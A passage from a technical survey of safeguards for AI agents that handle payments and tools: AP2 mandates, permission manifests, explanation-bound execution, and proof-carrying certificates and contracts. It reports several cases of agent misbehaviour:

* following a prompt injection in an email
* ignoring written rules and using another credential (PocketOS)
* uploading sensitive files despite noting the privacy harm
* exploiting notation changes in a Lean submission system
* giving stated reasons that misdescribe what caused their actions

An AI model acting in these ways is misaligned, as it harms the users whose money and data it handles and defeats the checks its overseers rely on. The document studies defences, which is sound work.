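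Those terms can also be used against the buyer. The documentation of UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting funds. If the buyer approved a misleading offer, the mandate may support the merchant's side of a dispute. AP2 specifies how to verify the evidence but leaves the rules for settling disputes to others.

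Independent researchers have mostly found weaknesses around the signatures. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one of five types of deployment. They emphasise that someone who manipulates the agent before the signing doesn't need to forge anything. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real shop.

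*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined AP2 and three other protocols with Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that violate a stated security property. Of the 86 cases, 46 were already known or served as calibration, and 40 were new findings, spread over the four protocols. The analysis found that individually valid steps can combine into a transaction that doesn't match what the user authorised. A merchant and a payment company can both do their own checks correctly and still miss the mismatch, because it arises from the relation between their steps.

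### Permission manifests

A mandate records what the user permits, but a website's owner may want to set conditions too. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* proposes that sites publish a small file, agent-permissions.json, that lists the interactions they allow and points agents to a programming interface where one exists. A shop might let agents search its catalogue and fill a basket but require a person to check out. The proposal is modelled on robots.txt, a file sites use to ask search engines' crawlers to avoid certain pages. Without a similar file for agents, many sites block all agents or use puzzles meant to keep out software, which also obstructs accessibility tools and other welcome uses.

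A manifest is easy to write, but an agent can ignore it. PocketOS's agent also had written rules against destructive commands, and nothing outside the model enforced them. The proposal relies on developers to make their agents comply, so that sites can concentrate on blocking the agents that don't. Sites then have to recognise those agents, which is difficult if the agents use an ordinary browser as a person would.

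Either the site or the agent's operator can enforce the manifest. The site can refuse forbidden requests on its own server, for instance by rejecting any agent's purchase that lacks a valid mandate. The operator can have an enforcement point read the manifest and block any call outside it. The enforcement point should let an action run only if both the user and the site allow it, so that a dishonest site can turn the agent away but cannot give it permission to spend more of the user's money.

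## Reasons turned into checkable claims: explanation-bound tool execution

A mandate or a narrow credential limits what an agent can do, but neither records why the agent chose a particular action. Agents readily give reasons, but those reasons are hard to use safely. Hospital auditors learned little from free-text reasons, and Anthropic at first withheld the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier because they could mislead it. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a way to use an explanation without trusting it. The agent divides its reasons into separate claims, and the server that receives the tool call checks each claim against its own records.

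### Why a written reason is not permission

An agent can be wrong about the facts it cites. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. It may refund the right charge without checking that the charge was a duplicate, so its stated reason is a guess that happened to be true. In the paper's tests, agents correctly judged whether a proposed action should go ahead in 78% to 98% of cases, but succeeded in 31% to 61% when they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take one action. The two sets of cases differ, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but many failures came from acting before the evidence was complete.

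A wrong reason can also convince the person who reads it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutors and paid online participants who made tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more wrong decisions than people who saw none, including when the suggestion came as written reasoning. When shown only the reasoning, the tutors did not differ significantly from the other participants.

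An agent's stated reason may have little to do with what caused its action. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two of the code's parameters. They could identify the misleading names as the cause only because they changed the prompt and reran the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' finding that when models trained to reason before answering relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Even a correct reason may not affect what the agent does. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running GPT-4.1, now an old model, noted that uploading sensitive files to a public space would violate privacy, and then uploaded them.

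Letting an agent certify its own facts adds no protection. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, tested this on recorded tasks, 4,805 of them unsafe. When the model that proposed an action also certified the facts needed to authorise it, every unsafe action went through, just as with no defence. This result is nearly inevitable, since a model that misreads an invoice and proposes a payment will certify the same misreading. They propose rejecting the model's free text as evidence and having separate programs certify each fact.

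### Claims and server records

Zhu and Wang also keep free text from affecting the decision. With each tool call, the agent submits a form with fixed fields, and it may add a short summary solely for people to read. Fixed fields also avoid the problem of extracting a conclusion from prose. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of simulated agents, measured how often agents' actions did not match their stated conclusions. The measured rate differed about tenfold depending on whether a program searched for phrases or read an explicit decision tag.

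The table shows the main claims and what the server does when one is wrong.

| Claim | Server record used to check it | Result of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: what kind of action the user requested | A certificate derived from the user's request | Denial |
| Tool: which operation the agent is calling | The actual call and the list of tools allowed for this request | Denial |
| Payload: the target, amount, fields and destination | The call's arguments and the certificate's limits | Denial |
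| Policy: which rules apply | The current policy | Denial for a wrong rule |
| Risk: how serious the action is | The server's own rating | Review if the agent understates it |
| Provenance: which untrusted material was in the agent's context | The server's record of that material | Denial if the agent omits it |
| Freshness: which versions of the request, policy and payload the agent used | Hashes of the current versions | Denial if a version is out of date |

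A single conflict that requires denial stops the action. If there is no such conflict, but a claim is missing or the server's own record is unavailable, the action goes to review. Review can produce a draft for a person to consider, but it can't run the action. If the person approves the draft, the server must load the current records and repeat the whole check. The action also goes to review if the agent declares high uncertainty, but the agent gets no advantage from declaring low uncertainty. If every claim matches, the action is eligible to run, but the server still sends it to review if it rates the tool as high risk.

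The intent certificate comes from an earlier design described in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026). The server derives the certificate from the user's authenticated message and gives no authority to attachments, web pages or tool output. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50, the certificate rules out a call for 2350. However, a language model may help produce the certificate and can misread the request. In trials with three models, the earlier system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted 9% to 27% of the unsafe cases as drafts, depending on the model. Zhu and Wang identify the certificate's precision as the main remaining bottleneck. If the certificate is too broad, a later check against it will be too lenient.

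### A refund on one order

Suppose a customer service worker tells an agent to refund order 4821, up to $127. The server records this limit in the intent certificate and rates refunds as medium risk. For amounts, Zhu and Wang's rule is

amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount in the certificate.

The agent calls the refund tool for $127 in each of the cases below. All its other claims match the server's records.

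| | Matching claims | Conflicting claims | Incomplete claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | $127 | $27 | None |
| Comparison | 127 ≤ 127 ≤ 127 | 127 is more than 27 | The server cannot complete it |
| Decision | Eligible to run | Denied | Sent to review |

An ordinary spending limit would allow the refund in the middle column, because $127 is within what the worker authorised. The conflict is between the agent's account of the action and the action itself. Perhaps the refund should have been $27 for one item, and the agent entered the total for the whole order. The server can't determine which figure is right, so it refuses the call.

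The rule can also refuse a legitimate refund because the agent described it badly. If the agent requests a $27 refund but claims an upper limit of $200, the server denies the call because the claim exceeds the certificate's limit, even though the refund is well within it. Conversely, if the correct refund is $27 but the agent both claims and requests $127, the claim matches the request and the server doesn't detect the error.

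### What the claims add to a policy check

The server combines the check on the claims with two other decisions, one from its ordinary authorization rules and one from its controls on the action's effects. It orders the possible decisions as allow < review < deny and takes the strictest:

final decision = max(authorization, claims, effect controls).

The maximum can't be less strict than any of its parts, so no explanation, however convincing, can make the server run an action that the ordinary rules refuse. This assumes that every call passes through the server and that its records are correct and current. If the server's policy wrongly allows refunds on closed accounts, accurate claims won't correct it.

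A layer that can only restrict is worth having if it stops something the other checks would allow. For many dangerous actions, the server doesn't need the agent's claims. In a refund example from *Agents as Software* (2026), a monitor blocks the payment because the records show that the customer has not returned the goods, and the agent offers no explanation because none would help. *LEANGUARD* (2026) likewise describes a system that takes the facts its policy needs from the company's records, so an agent can't satisfy the policy by claiming that a customer has approved.

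Claims are useful when the call looks acceptable but the agent's description of it is wrong, which suggests that the agent has misunderstood something. For example, the agent may have confused two amounts, relied on a policy that has since changed, or failed to mention an untrusted document in its context. The server also records which claim failed, so a reviewer can see the specific problem without assessing a paragraph of reasons.

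Claims offer much less protection when planted text has redirected the agent. The agent can describe its harmful call accurately, so its claims about the payload will match the call. If the server stops the call, it is because the call conflicts with the user's request, and the server could have found that conflict without the claims.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, including 96 in which a claim or call contained a serious contradiction. A version that accepted any written justification allowed 62.5% of the 96, and the full version allowed none. However, the researchers took the correct answers from the same rules that the program implements, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows those rules. The tests also don't show what the claims add, because none of the weaker versions kept all the server's records and dropped only the claims.

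A second test used 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo's banking tasks. Every version stopped all 12 from running immediately, because the server rated the payment tools as high risk and sent the calls to review. The full version denied them outright, which has some value because a person who approves drafts out of habit can't approve a call the server has already denied. But the explanations in this test described the calls accurately, so the server found the conflict by comparing the call with the user's task.

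### The record of 224 attempts

Zhu and Wang also tested whether language models could fill in the form. In results dated 12 July 2026, four models each attempted 12 invented tasks twice. The proposed action was acceptable in four of the tasks. In another four, the explanation had a problem that the model could fix. In the last four, the action itself went beyond the request, for example by sending data to an extra destination, so no honest explanation could make it acceptable.

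"Agreement" means that the verifier, the program that checks the claims, reached the decision the researchers had specified for the task. For an action that went beyond the request, that decision was denial. The later counts come from running a newer version of the verifier on the saved claims, without calling the models again.

| Group | What the model did | Agreement in the original record | Agreement with the newer verifier |
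|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Filled in the form for each task | 71 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Ordinary retry | Tried again after feedback, even if the first attempt was right | 66 of 96 | 65 of 96 |
| Planted defect | Corrected an explanation that the researchers had made invalid | 19 of 32 | 17 of 32 |

The totals combine very different results from individual models. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B agreed on all 24 of their first attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed on all 16 that received a response, and the service failed on the other eight. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B agreed on seven, the only attempts in which the program could read its output. Most of the disagreement on first attempts therefore came from failed calls and unreadable forms.

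Feedback made little difference. Agreement fell by five between the first attempt and the retry, with four of the five due to further service failures with DeepSeek's model. Correcting a planted defect was harder for some models. GPT-OSS succeeded in all eight attempts, but Qwen, which had made no mistakes on its own forms, succeeded in only two.

The newer verifier changed 56 decisions, all to stricter outcomes. Neither version allowed any of the 64 first attempts and retries on actions that went beyond the request. This is encouraging, but the 64 attempts covered only four different actions, and some attempts went to review instead of being denied.

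The test was easier than real use because the prompt gave each model the server's current records and told it to describe the action truthfully, so the model mainly had to copy facts into the right fields. Zhu and Wang had also revised the prompt during development and left out models that were unavailable or timed out. No attacker adapted to the defence, no people reviewed the drafts, and no action ran. The results therefore can't show how often the layer would stop a harmful refund or block a legitimate one, or whether a model's claims reflect its actual reasons.

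Other researchers would struggle to check the results because Zhu and Wang did not save the models' full responses and have not released their code or detailed data. Their layer works with OpenPort, a system that the company Accentrust oversees. Both are affiliated with Accentrust and disclose this as a possible competing interest.

### Certificates that record an action

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), by Zexun Wang of Ond Holdings, attaches a certificate to each important action, but the certificate does not prove that the action is safe. Wang wanted one form of record for agents that run on very different products. The system creates the certificate in five steps. It decides whether the action may proceed, opens a record, notes the agent's assumptions, waits for approval if the policy requires it, and records the outcome.

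For the refund, the certificate could show who requested it, which account the agent used, where the money went and who approved it. A blocked refund would also get a certificate, so an auditor could see that the agent had tried. A hash of its contents helps the auditor detect later changes. A complete, unaltered certificate doesn't guarantee that the refund was right, because a manager could have approved it for the wrong customer.

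The certificate also shows whether the system could have stopped the action. Some agent products let an outside program hold an action until someone approves it. Others only send a report afterwards, and Wang's system labels their actions "observe-only". Auditors need this label because an approval in the record doesn't prove that the agent waited for it.

Wang tested the system on 96 cases, made by running 24 templates on four kinds of agent product. It chose the expected decision in all of them, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58.3%. Wang withholds the cases and the exact thresholds, so outsiders can't determine how much the test favoured the system. On average, the certificates contained only 51.6% of the expected receipts from the products, partly because some products report an action only after it has happened.

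When Wang removed the information about destinations and accounts, the share of correct decisions fell to 87.5%. Removing the part that protects the record's integrity changed no decisions, but the record lost its stable fingerprint. That part of the "proof" helps an auditor trust the record later.

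## A proof with every action: Proof-Carrying Contracts

Wang's certificates record an action so that someone can examine it later. A mathematical proof can establish, before the action runs, that none of its possible outcomes will break a stated limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent supply such a proof with every tool call. It adapts proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s for safely running programs from untrusted sources.

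### Finding a proof and checking it

With proof-carrying code, the owner of a computer sets a safety policy, which might specify the parts of memory a program may read or change. Whoever supplies a program must also supply a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so it doesn't need to monitor the running program. Tampering with the program usually makes the check fail. If an altered program passes, it still obeys the policy, because the computer checks the proof against the program it received.

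*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. The filters run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can corrupt the whole machine. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. Finding the proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, according to Lee (1996), and longer when the proving program got stuck and a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic.

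Checking a proof is easier than finding one because a formal proof spells out every step. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Someone looking for a proof has to choose among many possible steps without knowing which lead to the conclusion. Similarly, checking a completed sudoku is quicker than solving one. In a rich enough logic, no program can decide for every statement whether it is true, but a simple program can still check any proof it is given.

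The recipient can therefore accept proofs from anyone, including a language model that often gets them wrong, since a faulty proof fails the check. Necula and Lee's proofs each covered a finished program. An agent has no finished program because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so Ciliberto and colleagues require a separate proof for each tool call.

### A contract for a trip

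Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's own agent does the work, and the family can't inspect it. The two parties sign a contract in a formal language, with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Only the designated consulate may receive the passport.
- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

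The contract also sets a goal of a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. Before work starts, the system takes the agency's 300-euro fee from the family and holds it. Once the agent proves that the goal is met, the system pays the agency without asking the family again, so the family can't withhold money the agency has earned. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

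No formula can express whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an "expert", in this case a model prompted to rate hotels from photos and reviews. They fix the model and prompt at signing, and the expert's recorded rating counts as the truth under the contract.

A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It runs the agent in a sandbox and holds the passport, the fee and the payment credentials. The agent can affect the outside world only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. Before signing, both parties can confirm that the Airlock is the version they agreed on through remote attestation, in which the computer's hardware provides evidence of what software it is running.

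### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock's state consists of the facts that matter to the contract, such as the money committed, the hotels booked and who has received the passport. Each tool has a model that describes every state the tool could lead to. The model for booking must include a confirmation, a rejection and a request that gets no answer, along with anything else that might change in the meantime.

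For each call, the Airlock derives a statement that the agent must prove, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation. Write C(s) if state s satisfies all the clauses, and D(i, s, s′) if the tool's model allows a call with input i to lead from s to s′. The agent sees only part of the state. It must prove that for every state s that satisfies C and is consistent with what it sees,

there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C(s′).

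The second half requires every possible outcome, including states partway through the call, to respect the clauses. The first half rules out inputs for which the model describes no outcomes. Without it, "every outcome is safe" would be trivially true for those inputs, and the agent could run a call whose effects nobody had described.

Hidden information makes the proof harder. If the agent couldn't see how much it had already committed, it would have to prove that a new booking fits the budget for every possible earlier total, up to and including 2,000 euros. It therefore couldn't book anything.

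The agent submits the call with a proof written in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can correct the proof or try a different action. If the checker is sound, the agent can't get a forbidden call approved by rewording it, as it might with auto mode's classifier, because no proof of a false statement exists.

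The world can change while the agent is writing its proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step that can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request sets a limit on how many control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must hold after any number of steps up to that limit.

Control steps matter most when doing nothing also costs money. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. If b is the bill so far, r the rate at which it can rise and h the time needed to stop the jobs, the clause is

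b + r·h ≤ B,

where B is the budget. Suppose the budget is $100, the bill is $80 and rises by $2 a minute, and stopping takes five minutes. The Airlock then has to keep $10 in reserve for the shutdown, so it can wait at most another five minutes before it must act.

### Staying within 2,000 euros

When the agent books a room, the Airlock first enters the most the hotel could charge in a ledger and only then sends the payment instruction. If r₁, …, rₙ are the amounts already in the ledger, the agent must prove for a new payment of up to q that

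(r₁ + … + rₙ) + q ≤ 2,000.

With an empty ledger, a 900-euro booking satisfies this, since 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000. The next payment must satisfy 900 + q ≤ 2,000, so q can be at most 1,100 euros, including fees. If a room costs 1,080 euros and the payment company may add a fee of up to 30, q is 1,110 and the agent can't prove the statement.

The table follows a session that Ciliberto and colleagues wrote to illustrate the system. The agent has mixed motives because one hotel pays the agency a commission. The agent books the other two nights separately.

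| Agent's call | Relevant fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the commission, for 260 euros | It has no recorded rating | Refused |
| Ask the expert to rate the Belvedere, then ask again | The first answer is on record | Both calls run, and both return 5 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for 900 euros | The expert has rated it 8, and 900 ≤ 2,000 | Runs |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | The address is not the consulate's | Refused |
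| Claim the fee | The visa is still pending | Refused |
| Send the passport to the consulate | The consulate is an approved recipient | Runs, and the consulate grants the visa |
| Claim the fee again | The goal now holds | Runs, and the agency receives 300 euros |

The email contained a prompt injection, and the agent followed it. The Airlock stopped the attack without detecting it, because no proof could show that the address was an approved recipient. The agent also couldn't paste the passport's contents into another message, because the Airlock never shows them to the agent.

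The ledger protects the family's money only if it reflects what hotels can actually charge. For each payment instruction j, Ciliberto and colleagues require

amount charged ≤ limit set with the payment company ≤ amount in the ledger.

Adding up these inequalities over all instructions shows that the total charged can't exceed 2,000 euros. The payment company is responsible for the first inequality and the Airlock for the second. If the company lets charges exceed a limit slightly, the Airlock has to record the higher figure. It also has to record the amount before sending the instruction. Otherwise the agent could commit the same money twice, because a hotel may charge the card before any receipt arrives.

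This caution can make unspent money unavailable. The Airlock never removes or reduces an entry, because a late charge might still arrive. If the Aurora never answered the 900-euro request, the agent could retry the same payment without counting it twice. But if it switched to another hotel, it would have only 1,100 euros left, even though nobody had charged the family.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

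Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The Airlock pays the fee only if the goal held when payment began. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. These guarantees limit harm but don't ensure that the agent succeeds. If it can't find any proofs, it does nothing, and the family gets a refund but doesn't get the trip.

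The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's honesty or competence.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | A bug lets the agent "prove" that a rating of 5 is at least 7 |
| Complete tool models | Each model includes every state the call could lead to | The booking tool replaces a full hotel with an unrated one, and the model omits this |
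| Safe start and control | The contract starts within its clauses, and the control step keeps it there | The control step waits too long to start the refund before the deadline |
| Correct execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked, and only once | It checks a payment of 900 euros and sends one of 9,000 |
| Faithful records | The state remains a true description of the world | A hotel charges more than the limit, and the ledger doesn't show it |
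| Adequate clauses | The clauses are enough to protect what the parties want protected | No clause covers cancellation terms, and the family loses its money when plans change |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds another payment credential and books directly |

The checker is one of the easier of these to secure, because it is a small program and several independent checkers can examine the same proof. If all of them must accept it, a false proof gets through only if every checker is wrong. A subtler risk is that the checker verifies the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited changes of notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs. An agent that could redefine the obligation to mean "true" could prove it without showing anything about the call. The Airlock therefore has to build the statement itself from definitions the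 agent can't change.

Isolation matters because the agent needs a proof only when it acts through the guarded route. An agent that found another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, could spend the family's money without a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues consider including such direct actions in the tool models, but then every call would have a possible outcome that breaks the contract, so the agent couldn't prove any of them safe. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is the practical solution. Confidentiality is harder to preserve. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, including the family's mail.

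The assumptions about outside services are the hardest to establish. A proof can show that the Airlock records each payment before sending it, but it can't guarantee that a hotel will honour a reservation. A genuine confirmation shows only that the booking service sent it. If the goal requires only recorded confirmations, the hotel could cancel the day after the agency collects its fee. The parties can instead require reservations that the hotel has promised to hold until a stated date, but they then depend on the hotel keeping its promise.

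Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list every such assumption before signing and agree on how to handle each one. They might prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. They can reuse much of this work by building contracts from modules, such as a payment module that comes with its own tools and proofs. But the family may still need an ordinary legal claim against a hotel or payment company that breaks its promise.

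### What the parties meant

An agent can fulfil a contract and still book a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The formal goal of their own travel contract has a similar gap. It requires a hotel booking for each of the three nights but doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city. An agent could book three highly rated hotels in three countries, prove the goal and collect the fee.

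The contract also limits the agency's conflict of interest without removing it. The agent can't book the Belvedere because the expert rated it 5. If the expert had rated it 7, the agent could have chosen it for the commission over a better and cheaper hotel. The agent could also spend nearly all of the 2,000 euros when 1,000 would have been enough. AP2's signed mandates have the same limitation.

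Once someone has defined the protection formally, for example as "total charges never exceed 2,000 euros", a proof can show that the clauses guarantee it, but not that the definition matches what the family wanted. A mismatch may matter more as agents improve, because a proof-based system lets the agent take any action it can justify. A capable agent with its own interests can look for actions that satisfy the clauses but that the family would never have accepted.

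Using the expert creates another gap, because a hotel could write its description to appeal to the rating model, or put instructions to the model in its reviews. Every proof that used the resulting 8 would still be valid. Fixing the model and prompt in advance stops the agency from later choosing ones that give higher ratings, and keeping the first rating stops it from asking again until it gets a better one, but neither makes the rating accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and misleading cases before signing, and agreeing on what new evidence would justify another rating.

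For the clauses, Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer" agents that would draft a contract from what the parties want, explain it in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy the contract but might be unwelcome. The family would probably notice the problem faster from the itinerary with three countries than from the formula. They would have to review such examples only once per contract, which should help them avoid approval fatigue. But a formalizer can also miss a case, and Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested one.

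### Proofs compared with policies

Progent uses symbolic policies alone to determine whether a call may run. To ensure that a policy is safe, its author has to consider every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. With Proof-Carrying Contracts, the author states what must remain true, and the agent has to justify each action. Ciliberto and colleagues compare their budget clause with a policy that caps each night at 600 euros. The policy keeps the total within 2,000 euros, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros even if the next two cost 500 each, for a total of 1,900.

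This comparison understates what policies can do. A policy that keeps a running total, as AP2's budget limit does, would accept the 900-euro night. The example proofs for the hotel booking, the passport and the fee also rely on Lean's "decide" command, which calculates the answer. An ordinary program with a ledger, a table of ratings and a list of approved recipients could make the same decisions without requiring anything from the agent.

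Proofs are more useful when the safety of an action depends on a long argument. Ciliberto and colleagues show that any rule that safely decides from the same information can permit only calls whose obligation is true. If no program can decide the obligations in general, every such rule must refuse some safe calls, but an agent can still run those it proves safe. Switching to proofs from a policy already proved safe doesn't block any call the policy permits, because the agent can reuse the policy's proof for each one.

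These results take the tool models as given. If a model includes outcomes that can't happen, the agent may be unable to prove that a safe call is safe. Writing a good model is manageable for a payment or a booking, which has only a few known outcomes. It would be far harder for a coding agent's shell, where one command can start a script that does almost anything.

Narrower tools would help with the old branches on a shared server. A deletion tool could accept one branch name at a time, and a clause could require that the agent has deleted only branches its user created. To prove this, the agent would use the server's record of who created each branch. The clause would have to refer to the agent's own deletions, because if it required every colleague's branch to still exist, a colleague who deleted her own branch would break the contract.

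### Checked in Lean, untested with agents

Ciliberto and colleagues have published a version of their framework in Lean, with formal definitions, machine-checked proofs and a list of assumptions. The checked proofs make an error in the reasoning from assumptions to guarantees much less likely, but they provide no evidence that the assumptions hold for any particular hotel, payment company or computer.

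The paper reports no trial with live agents, so it is not known how often agents would find the proofs they need, how long this would take or how many tasks they would complete. The drop in completed tasks with CaMeL on AgentDojo shows how much a strong guarantee can limit agents in practice. Proofs could also cause delays, because a request expires if the agent takes too long, and some true obligations may be too hard for it to prove.

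Proofs for routine actions may be practical. A separate program can search for them, so the agent's model doesn't need to be good at mathematics. A payment module can include ready-made results, such as the most a payment can cost, which reduce many obligations to simple arithmetic. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, since a system that refused every call would never violate a contract. They would also measure the effort of writing contracts, which may determine whether anyone uses the system for a three-night trip. The current theory covers only one agent working under one contract.

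### Certificates for file actions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested a simpler scheme on an agent that manages files. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. A precondition for deletion might require that the file belong to the user and be more than 30 days old. When the agent proposes an action, the system checks the precondition, runs the action, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate. The certificates for a task form a chain in which each action starts from the state the previous one left.

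The certificates carry proofs, but the agent doesn't have to find them. The system evaluates conditions that a program can always decide, so in practice it works like a policy written in Lean. It also checks the result too late to prevent an irreversible deletion. Proof-Carrying Contracts would require the agent to show beforehand that every outcome in the tool's model is acceptable.

The test used GPT-5 in a sandbox with nine file tools and five tasks. Koomullil had intended to plant instructions for the agent, but GPT-5 refused them more than 95% of the time in a preliminary trial. He therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's work. This measures only the check, not how often an agent would propose such actions itself.

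| | Unsafe actions blocked | Harmless deletions and similar changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Blocklist of text patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) | 0 of 6 |
| Preconditions checked in Lean | 12 of 18 (67%) | 0 of 6 |

The Lean check did better than the blocklist but fell well short of the 95% target set before the test. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for its block rate runs from 44% to 89%. Because the test included only six harmless actions, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 39%.

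All six misses happened because the declared conditions allowed the actions. Five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, and the system blocked the sixth attempt. Koomullil argues that these five broke no rule and so shouldn't count as failures of the check. That is fair, but whoever chose them as unsafe actions evidently thought the agent shouldn't take them. The sixth miss was moving a recently changed file, which the check allowed because the rule for moving files, unlike some of the rules for deleting them, had no condition on age. Every certified action in the test satisfied its declared conditions, as Koomullil's Lean theorem states.

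## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the controls for agents by where each condition comes from and what happens when the agent acts.

| Control | Who writes the condition | Evidence used | Who checks it | Where it is enforced | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The user decides each case | The command and a short description | The user | The program that runs the agent's tools | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |
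| Sandbox | The user or company sets limits on files and addresses | The file or address a program tries to reach | The operating system and a network filter | The user's computer or a virtual machine | Prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's own use |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, with additions from the user's messages | The user's messages, the tool calls and some facts about the project | A second model | The program that runs the agent's tools | The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions |
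| Codex Auto-review | OpenAI, with the user's sandbox settings | The user's messages, the agent's updates and tool output | A second model | The edge of the sandbox | The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions |
| MiniScope | The service defines scopes, and the user grants them | The agent's planned calls | A solver, then the user | Between the agent and the service | 18% to 60% of simulated requests needed confirmation |
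| Progent | People write general rules, and a model writes the task's rules | The tool's name and arguments | A rule checker | Before each tool call | 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded |
| CaMeL | A model fixes the steps, and people write data policies | The source of every value | An interpreter | Before each tool call | With GPT-4o, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and the agent completed 53.6% of tasks |
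| PACE | A program derives limits from the user's request | Links between a call and earlier tool output | Two automatic checks | Before each tool call | At most 8.1% of the strongest AgentDojo attacks succeeded |
| Single-use approvals | The organisation sets the policy, and the user confirms the exact action | A stored record of that action | The service | The service | Of 32 simultaneous attempts, one succeeded in each of 100 tests |
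| AP2 mandates | The buyer | Signatures, hashes and limits | The merchant and payment companies | Checkout and payment | Researchers have demonstrated attacks, but not how often they work in real shops |
| Explanation-bound execution | The server's operator, with limits from the user's request | The agent's claims and the server's records | A program on the server | The server | The server allowed none of 96 contradictory cases that its developers wrote |
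| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The parties to the contract | A formal proof | A proof checker | The Airlock | Nothing yet with live agents |

In most of these designs, a person or a language model makes the judgment in advance, when writing the rule, policy or contract, and ordinary software makes the final check against it. This makes decisions repeatable, but a mistake in the rule, policy or contract affects every later action that relies on it. Approval prompts, auto mode and Auto-review leave more of the judgment until the agent acts, so they can take account of the particular case but may decide similar cases differently.

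### Broad grants, hidden effects and unguarded routes

If a user asks which meetings she has on Tuesday, an assistant with permission to read and change her whole calendar could also move a meeting, and no check would fail because the permission covers the change. Surapani and colleagues point out that a grant can be too broad in several ways. The agent may have tools it doesn't need, use a tool at a step that doesn't require it, supply arguments outside the task, receive too much data or give a subagent too much authority. MiniScope narrows the permitted operations. Progent, single-use approvals and AP2's mandates also narrow the arguments, and macaroons let an agent narrow the authority it passes on. Most of these designs check the request but not the reply, so an assistant that needs one day's appointments may receive a whole year's.

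A check can also be wrong about what an action does. For example, a tool called "save draft" might also notify everyone who shares the document. A rule based only on the tool's name and arguments would permit the call even if the user wanted no notifications. Proof-Carrying Contracts would catch this only if the model of the tool included the notification.

Zhou and Zhang propose a similar description, an effect contract, for access control in general. It would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who receives it, and what the tool may change in other systems. Like a tool's model, the list can cause wrong refusals if it includes effects the tool can't produce and can hide dangers if it omits real ones. Since outsiders often can't inspect a service's code, Zhou and Zhang suggest compiling the list from program analysis, records of past runs and developers' descriptions.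 Comparing versions would show when a tool has gained a new effect, so someone could review the existing permissions.

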